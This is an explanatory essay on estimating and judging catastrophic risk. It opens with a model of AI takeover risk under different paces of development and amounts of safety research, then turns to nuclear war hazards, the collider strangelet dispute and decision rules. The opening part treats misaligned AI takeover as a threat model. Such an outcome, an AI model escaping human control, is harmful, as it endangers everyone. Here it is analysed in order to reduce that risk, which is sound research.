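The state hazard is the monthly danger of operating a system at the current level of capability. The step hazard is the danger of each unit of capability gained, and the pace is the number of units gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both hazards.

The step hazard has no fixed annual rate, because the rate depends on how fast developers move. Suppose the steps between the two milestones carry a cumulative hazard of 0.7, which means about a 50% chance of catastrophe. If developers take those steps over eighteen months, the annual rate is 0.47, and if they take three years, it is 0.23. The total risk is the same in both cases, so treating the halved annual rate as a reduction factor would be a serious mistake.

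Slowing development raises the total risk if nobody learns anything in the extra time. Suppose the total risk is 75%, with half the cumulative hazard coming from the state and half from the steps. If development then takes twice as long at every level, the steps add as much hazard as before, but the cumulative state hazard doubles, and the total risk rises to 87.5%. A slower pace lowers the risk only if it gives people time to make the systems safer, or if they can pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly later.

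### Where the 75% comes from

In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes eighteen months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The 75% figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project. In the post, imagined outside assessors estimate a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed, and about 40% under a rule that limits each company's risk. AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast AI will develop and how hard it is to align.

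The 75% is therefore an illustrative judgement, like Garwin's 1%, and does not come from a count of accidents, a survey or a forecast with a track record. Gan says his numbers show what the example's judgements imply and are not estimates. He also reports lower figures. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5% to 10%. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), treats 75% as the upper end of a range.

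He uses the same example to estimate how well safety research works. He assumes that the 40% describes a world that pauses for a year at the start and does safety research at the usual rate. To lower the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of research must then remove 8.3% of all later hazard. A year of research therefore cuts later hazard by 64%, compared with 20% in Garwin's example. The actual hazard in Gan's scenario still rises about 250-fold over the eighteen months, because the systems become dangerous much faster than research makes them safe, though nobody has measured either rate.

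The same improvement in safety also changes the probability by different amounts depending on the baseline. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Halving every hazard reduces this to 0.69, and the probability falls to 50%, not to 37.5%. From a baseline of 25%, the same halving lowers the probability to 13.4%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on would lower the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The first drop is more than twice as large in percentage points, but in both cases the policy removes slightly less than half of the cumulative hazard.

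### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both danger and delay without knowing how productive safety research is. The danger limit is a hazard of 4.9% a month across three companies. The delay limit is twelve months, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development stopped.

Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so research would have to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity if all computing power is devoted to safety, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, consisting of 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If research productivity is less than 0.57 times the fitted value, 30 months is not enough, and the regulator cannot keep both promises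 under any policy.

Gan also finds a policy that works at somewhat higher productivity. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power quadruples in that year, following that path takes an eighth of its capacity instead of half, leaving the rest for safety.

| Productivity of safety research (fitted value = 1) | Result in Gan's scenario |
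|---|---|
| 0 | Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points |
| Below 0.57 | No policy can keep both promises |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown whether any policy can |
| 0.69 | A year of safety research first leaves an 8% risk |
| 1 | The same policy leaves a 2% risk |

Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least 1, another version of the policy would keep both promises while reducing that loss to 4.1%, and would leave an 8% risk. Evidence about productivity would therefore be valuable even if it didn't make the systems safer.

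The productivity thresholds stay the same if the baseline is 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because Gan lowers the danger limit in proportion. If the baseline were 25% and the limit stayed at 4.9% a month, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. A regulator with a fixed limit therefore needs to know the hazard as well as the productivity of research.

The results also depend on whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones. In a related calculation at the fitted productivity, a one-year pause at the start that moves computing power from capability research to safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. If half of the knowledge becomes useless by the final milestone, the risk falls only to about 31%. A later pause would help more if stronger systems also made safety research more productive, but it would not reduce the risk from earlier steps.

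All these figures count danger only until the final milestone, so they assume a time of perils that ends within a few years and leaves no further risk. Gan suggests that an advanced AI still under human control might help align its successors, which is a version of the AI argument that Thorstad set aside. The figures depend heavily on the assumption that no risk remains. Under the policy that leaves an 8% risk at a productivity of 0.69, the step hazard disappears when development stops, but the state hazard is still about 2.5% a month. Suppose the state hazard then fell only as fast as the usual safety research reduced it, by about 6% a month. Dividing the hazard by the rate of decline, as in Garwin's calculation, gives a further cumulative hazard of about 0.41, and the total risk would be 39% instead of 8%.

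## What a range can and cannot settle for policy

A government that cannot measure a risk may still be able to tell whether the risk is too high. It needs an acceptability threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe it will tolerate over a stated period. The risk is too high if even the lowest reasonable estimate is above the threshold, and tolerable if even the highest is below it. Better evidence matters to this judgement only when the threshold lies within the range of reasonable estimates.

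In Hellman's example, if people would tolerate a hazard of at most 0.0001% a year, a study showing only that the hazard was at least 0.001% would be enough to justify action. In his 2021 chapter, he contrasts a hazard of 1 in 100 million a year, which he would accept, with one of 1% a year, which he would not. The two differ by a factor of a million, so even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred could be enough to distinguish them.

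### Is 0.1% a year too much?

Hellman thinks the true hazard is probably above 0.1% a year, but he argues that even 0.1% would be unacceptable because it implies an almost 10% chance that civilization is destroyed within a century. This argument is stronger than his case for 1%, since it holds even if his critics are right that the hazard is only 0.1%.

The exact figure is 9.5%, assuming a constant hazard. If the hazard started at 0.1% and fell by 20% a year, the total would be only 0.5%. A constant hazard is a fair assumption if the question is whether present policies can continue unchanged, but it will not persuade someone who expects those policies to improve anyway.

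The argument also depends on 0.1% being the lowest reasonable value. Bundy's view of the Cuban crisis and the superforecasters' answers suggest lower hazards, and including them extends the bracket down to about 0.01%. The table shows how the conclusion varies with the bottom of the bracket and with how much risk people will tolerate.

| Highest tolerable risk over 100 years | Equivalent constant hazard | Verdict if the hazard is 0.1% to 10% | Verdict if the hazard is 0.01% to 10% |
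|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22% a year | Undecided | Undecided |
| 5% | 0.05% a year | Too high | Undecided |
| 0.5% | 0.005% a year | Too high | Too high |

Hellman also suggests that the tolerable yearly probability might fall over time, because a value that is unacceptable for a century might be acceptable for a decade. A yearly hazard of 0.1% adds up to about 1% over ten years. A government could reasonably accept that if it had a credible plan to lower the hazard by then. Without such a plan, it would be accepting the 9.5% risk that the same hazard produces over a century.

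The range can change with events. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the world before the war in Ukraine to somebody playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the world during the war to somebody playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, the annual risk would rise from about 1.2% to 17%, which is far above his usual range of 0.3% to 3%. His conclusion that the risk is too high still holds, because it depends only on the bottom of the range.

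Ranges can also settle which of two risks is greater. Hellman expects a full-scale war to kill over a billion people and a terrorist bomb fewer than 100,000, so terrorism could be the greater risk only if it were more than 10,000 times as likely. He thinks war would still be the greater risk if it killed 100 million people and terrorists killed a million, but with those death tolls the answer depends on the hazard of war. Garwin's estimate of a 20% yearly chance of nuclear terrorism would imply an average of 200,000 deaths a year. War would average 100,000 at a yearly hazard of 0.1%, and would be the greater risk only if its hazard were above 0.2%.

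### A threshold from 1957

Hellman looked for a threshold that was not just his own opinion. He found one through the journalist Eric Schlosser, who had obtained a declassified military study of how often the United States could tolerate an accidental nuclear explosion. The study, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), relied on earlier Army research into natural disasters. The Army's analysts worked out what size of nuclear explosion would have done similar damage to the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years. They reasoned that since the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. In peacetime, the study allowed one accident in 100,000 years for bombs above ten megatons (ten million tons of TNT) and one in 125 years for bombs of one to ten kilotons.

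Hellman writes in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* that the Sandia study never states a limit on expected deaths, but he thinks it aimed to match the number of Americans killed by natural disasters, about 500 a year. He then applied that standard to failures of deterrence. If a terrorist bomb would kill 100,000 Americans, the limit is 1 in 200 a year. If an all-out war would kill 100 million, the limit is 1 in 200,000 a year. In a summary for the Federation of American Scientists, he put the actual risk at 100 to 1,000 times that limit.

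One result puzzled Hellman. If 500 deaths a year corresponds to one large-bomb accident in 100,000 years, that accident must kill 50 million people, roughly a third of the American population at the time. He suspected sloppy work, but a more likely explanation is that he had compared the peacetime limit with the full disaster rate. In the 1957 study, that rate corresponds to the wartime limits, and the peacetime limits are about a tenth as high. With the wartime limit, about one accident in 10,000 years, the implied toll is 5 million, which is much easier to believe. The peacetime standard would then allow about 50 deaths a year instead of 500, and the limit for an all-out war would be about 1 in 2 million a year.

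This correction makes Hellman's conclusion stronger, but the standard is hard to defend for nuclear war. The command that published the study did not endorse its conclusions, and the study's author called the figures debatable, partly because people accept natural disasters as unavoidable but would blame the military for a nuclear one. The study also assumed that only one weapon would explode. A country can survive disasters that kill 500 people every year, but it might not survive a war that kills 100 million, even if such wars are so rare that the average number of deaths per year is the same. Hellman says he does not necessarily agree with the standard either.

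The limit is still a useful test because it is far below most of the hazard estimates. Estimates of the yearly hazard from major crises ranged from 0.0004% to 4.2%. Only the lowest meets Hellman's limit of 0.0005%, and none meets the corrected limit.

### The collider dispute

Showing that a risk is acceptable requires a trustworthy upper limit on it. Physicists tried to provide such a limit in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together. Some people feared that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing a type of quark not found in ordinary atoms. A negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb nuclei until it had consumed the Earth.

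Nobody could estimate the risk of a collider destroying the Earth from past accidents, so Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural versions of the experiment. Heavy nuclei sometimes collide nearly head-on in space. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would drift into the gas clouds that form stars and later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, from which Dar and his co-authors calculated that each collision had at most about a 1 in 10^19 chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would make about 20 billion collisions a year, so the risk would be at most 2 in a billion a year. They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound" and concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years.

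The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that a long average wait for a disaster does not imply safety for that long. If the hazard were at the limit, the cumulative hazard over 500 million years would be 1, and the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) also argued that the limit was too weak for the stakes. Over RHIC's planned ten years, it allowed a 2 in 100 million chance of disaster. With six billion people alive, that is an expected 120 deaths. He thought no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone was at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives.

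Brookhaven's own reviewers based their limits on the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years. Depending on the assumptions, the limits ran from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000 over the life of the experiment. The highest allows an expected 60,000 deaths. In the first version of their review, they said that a limit as high as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent reports that they withdrew such claims after he criticised them. In the revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues decline to say what limit would be acceptable and rely on theory instead. They argue that a disaster would require small strangelets to be stable enough, negatively charged and possible to make in a collider, conditions that physicists consider individually unlikely.

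The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than the limits suggest. Kent explains in a note added in 2015 that the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving if the risk were at the stated limit. The usual standard sets the limit where that chance falls to one in twenty, which would make each limit three times higher.

Kent multiplied the limit by the world's population to test whether the limit was reassuring. His rule is to ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were as high as the limit allows. If we would not, the limit alone is not reassuring, though other arguments may be. Alvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent was not forecasting deaths, but as a forecast it would be absurd, because the true risk might be zero, and Kent says it is exactly zero if current theory is right.

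Kent wants people with no stake in an experiment to help set limits on its risk long before it begins. He knew of one earlier case in which a scientist had stated a numerical limit. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of global catastrophe were above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent could find no calculation that would produce such a number, and the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up.

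### When the argument itself may be wrong

An upper limit can also fail because the reasoning behind it is mistaken. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) discusses properties of strangelets that would make the astronomical limits worthless. Jaffe and colleagues concede that this would happen if strangelets decayed after a fraction of a second, because those made in space would vanish before reaching a star, but one made at RHIC might survive long enough to do harm.

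Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a general rule. A calculated risk is the chance of disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound, so the overall chance is

(risk if sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance that it is flawed)

When the calculated risk is tiny, the risk from a possible flaw in the argument can be much larger. By one count, Dar's argument has about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. If a flawed argument meant a yearly chance of disaster of only one in a million, a figure chosen for illustration, the possibility of error would contribute a risk of 3 in a billion. That is more than the 2 in a billion the argument was meant to establish.

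Safety arguments do contain errors. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for survivorship bias. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the experiment still seemed safe.

Ord and his co-authors may therefore be too strict about RHIC's successor, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. They suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong. For the collider to be acceptable, the risk of disaster if the report is wrong must then be below 0.15%, which they say nobody should assume without a substantial argument. But even if the report is wrong, a disaster would still require the hypothetical particle or black hole to exist and behave in the worst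 way, and that may be very unlikely for other reasons.

They recommend using several independent arguments, so that the conclusion fails only if all of them do. The collider's safety report did this for black holes. It argued first that they would evaporate at once, and second that if they did not, they would also keep their electric charge. Its third argument was that if they could lose their charge, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed certain stars. This is more convincing than an extremely small probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis, recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the report, mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10^40 at an Oxford conference, but no human reasoning is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

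The same rule makes it harder to show that the risk of nuclear war is low than to show that it is high. Suppose an analyst calculates a hazard of 0.0001% a year, is 99% sure the calculation is right, and would put the hazard at 1% if it is wrong. The analyst's overall estimate is then about 0.01%, which is a hundred times the calculated value and twenty times Hellman's limit from the 1957 study. Doubt has much less effect on a high estimate. Someone who gives Hellman's argument for 1% only a 50% chance of being right must still put the hazard at 0.5% or more.

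### Facts, values and alternatives

Two former American defence secretaries disagreed about nuclear deterrence. James Schlesinger thought the United States would need it "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara thought that human fallibility and nuclear weapons would eventually destroy nations. Hellman, in *When the risk is highly uncertain, how do you determine who's right?*, treats this as a disagreement about whether the risk is acceptable. They may have estimated the hazard differently, tolerated different amounts of risk, or disagreed about the alternatives, and evidence about the hazard is relevant only to the first of these.

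Proposed thresholds differ far more than estimates of the hazard do. Kent derived a threshold from British rules for nuclear waste, which require the risk from certain events to be below one in a million a year. Such an event would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling the rule up to the whole human population gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year. Also counting the people who could live during the next billion years lowers the limit to about 1 in 10^22.

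| Basis of the threshold | Highest tolerable chance per year |
|---|---|
| American deaths from natural disasters (Hellman) | 1 in 200,000 |
| The same, with the 1957 peacetime limit | 1 in 2 million |
| Extinction-level asteroid (Hellman) | 1 in 100 million |
| British radiation rules, scaled up (Kent) | 1 in 10^15 |
| The same, counting future lives (Kent) | 1 in 10^22 |

Kent rejects comparisons with asteroids, because an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse the deaths by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. His own limits are for a disaster that kills everyone, so limits for a nuclear war with survivors would be looser. But all five thresholds are below 0.01% a year, the bottom of the wider bracket for nuclear war. Anyone who accepts that bracket must therefore conclude that the risk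 is too high, whichever of the five thresholds they use.

All five also ignore the benefits of taking the risk. Kent's critics raised this objection, since no risk is worth taking without some benefit. He answered that the benefits of an experiment might justify its risk but could not make the risk negligible. The same is true of deterrence. The 1957 study held that a country must accept some danger of accidents if it wants to be able to retaliate. Deterrence fails every test in the table when judged by its dangers alone, but whatever replaced it might fail them too.

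Hellman thinks we should decide whether the risk is acceptable before looking at ways to reduce it, because a measure that would be dangerous at a hazard of 0.0001% could be highly desirable at 1%. This is true of a measure that removes part of the existing hazard but adds a new one. For example, a measure that halves the existing hazard and adds 0.01% a year would raise a hazard of 0.0001% about a hundredfold, but lower a hazard of 1% to 0.51%. The choice therefore depends on the size of the current hazard, not on whether that hazard is acceptable. Even a tolerable risk is worth halving if that can be done safely and at no cost, and an intolerable risk does not justify a measure that increases it.

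### Abolition or managed deterrence

Nye and the abolitionists may disagree more about facts than about values. In The Strategist, Nye quotes Garwin's figure of 5% for all time and concludes, "We can live moral lives with that probability." Hellman considers almost 10% over a century unacceptable. Someone willing to tolerate a 7% risk could agree with both, accepting the first figure and rejecting the second.

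The main disagreement is about the reduction factor. Abolitionists assume that the hazard stays constant while nuclear weapons exist, whereas Nye cites Garwin's hazard, which falls over time. Each conclusion follows from its assumption, but neither the record since 1949 nor the forecasts of what policies would achieve can show which assumption is right. The model therefore gives no basis for choosing between the two policies.

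Even if the reduction factor were known, it would not settle which policy to choose. If the hazard is constant, something has to change, but any change that makes the hazard fall fast enough would do. A falling hazard does not vindicate deterrence either, since governments might achieve the fall by dismantling weapons. Nye wants to reduce the role of nuclear weapons over time, but not to abolish them. He doubts that nine or more states with different ideologies could coordinate abolition, and he thinks that a country that disarmed alone could embolden aggressors. When he wrote in 2022, none of the nine nuclear-armed states had signed the United Nations treaty banning the weapons.

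A fair comparison therefore needs a hazard rate for abolition too. Suppose, for illustration, that disarming takes twenty years, that tension during that time doubles the yearly hazard from 1% to 2%, and that a 0.1% yearly chance of rearmament and war remains afterwards.

| Path from a hazard of 1% | War within 100 years | War within 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, constant hazard | 63% | 99% |
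| Deterrence, hazard falls 2% a year | 35% | 39% |
| Deterrence, hazard falls 20% a year | 5% | 5% |
| Abolition, as described | 38% | 59% |

With these numbers, abolition is much safer than deterrence with a constant hazard, slightly more dangerous over a century than deterrence with a 2% yearly cut, and far more dangerous than deterrence on Garwin's schedule. If disarmament were calmer or rearmament less likely, this ranking could change.

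### Counting conventional wars

Abolition might also make conventional war between great powers more likely, but Scouras concludes that the data do not show whether nuclear weapons will go on deterring large wars. Supporters of the weapons often cite a graph, reproduced in the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, in which war deaths since 1945 are a smaller share of the world's population than in any period since 1600. Scouras reports that researchers who reanalyzed the graph found serious errors. They could not reproduce it from the cited data, and it combined incompatible databases and covered periods of unequal length. In the corrected version, which shows each year separately, the share of people killed since the Second World War is similar to that in many earlier periods. Quiet periods have also usually followed major wars, so nuclear weapons may have contributed little to the recent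 one.

Lundgren's estimates show how much this uncertainty matters. Take his 2.5% yearly chance of a general war in a world without nuclear weapons, and suppose that such a war would kill 100 million people and a nuclear war a billion. Conventional wars in that world would then kill 2.5 million people a year on average. If nuclear weapons prevent a share s of those wars, they save as many lives as they cost when

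nuclear hazard = 0.25% × s

If the weapons prevent 64.8% of such wars, as Lundgren estimates, the break-even hazard is 0.16% a year. Over his 95% interval, the break-even hazard runs from about 0.001% to 0.25%. If the nuclear hazard is between 0.3% and 3%, as Hellman believes, the weapons cause more deaths than they prevent, however many wars they prevent. But a range of 0.01% to 10% includes most of the break-even values, so anyone who accepts that range cannot tell which policy saves more lives.

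Hellman's range no longer settles the policy question if disarmed countries could rearm. If one in ten general wars in a disarmed world led the combatants to rebuild nuclear weapons and fight a nuclear war, the break-even hazard would rise by 0.25 percentage points, to between 0.25% and 0.5%, which overlaps the bottom of his range. The death tolls are also guesses, and a larger toll for nuclear war would lower the break-even hazard.

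Scouras regards both abolishing nuclear weapons worldwide and relying on widespread missile defences as untested gambles. He favours slow, measured reductions that keep the American arsenal equal to its largest rival's. This is a cautious choice when the odds are unknown, though other policies could also be called cautious.

### Two rules for choosing without probabilities

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. Neither rule requires probabilities for the circumstances.

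Suppose the hazard is 1% a year and a government must choose between two policies. Policy A immediately and permanently halves the hazard to 0.5%. Policy B either cuts the hazard by 2% every year or fails and leaves it at 1%.

| Probability of war | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 39% | 92% |
| Policy B, if it works | 35% | 39% |
| Policy B, if it fails | 63% | 99% |

Maximin picks policy A for both horizons because A's worst-case chance of war is lower, at 39% rather than 63% over the shorter horizon and 92% rather than 99% over 500 years. It would do so even if policy B were almost sure to work. Over 500 years, that means accepting a nearly certain war to lower the worst-case chance by seven percentage points.

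With minimax regret, the choice depends on the horizon. Over a century, choosing A when B would have worked adds about 4 percentage points to the risk, while choosing B when it fails adds 24, so the rule picks A. Over 500 years, the first mistake adds 52 points and the second 7.5, so the rule picks B. The choice switches from A to B at about 195 years.

Somebody willing to state a probability that Policy B will work can compare the two policies' average risks. Policy B is better over a century only if it has at least an 85% chance of working, but over 500 years a 13% chance is enough. Since there is little evidence that anyone can keep cutting the hazard for generations, 85% would be hard to justify, but 13% would be much easier. People who agree on all the facts may therefore choose different policies because they care about different time horizons.

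A well-known flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the government also considers immediate disarmament, which would lower the risk over a century to 5% in circumstances where policy B works, but raise it to 90% where B fails. The largest regrets become 34 percentage points for A, 30 for B and 51 for disarmament. Minimizing the largest regret now means choosing B instead of A, although neither policy has changed.

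The example also assumes that the choice is permanent. If the government could tell after ten years that policy B had failed, and then switched to policy A, the risk over a century in the bad case would be 42% instead of 63%. The largest regret from trying B first would be 3 percentage points, less than the 4 from choosing A at the start, so a minimax-regret rule would favour trying B first even over a century. Nobody could observe the hazard directly, so the government would have to judge whether B had failed from signs such as whether treaties were holding and rivals were still adopting new safeguards.

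If the government can adopt both policies, it needs neither rule. Halving the hazard at once and then trying to cut it by 2% a year gives a 22% risk over 500 years if the yearly cuts work and 92% if they fail. Both risks are lower than under policy B alone, and neither is higher than under policy A alone.
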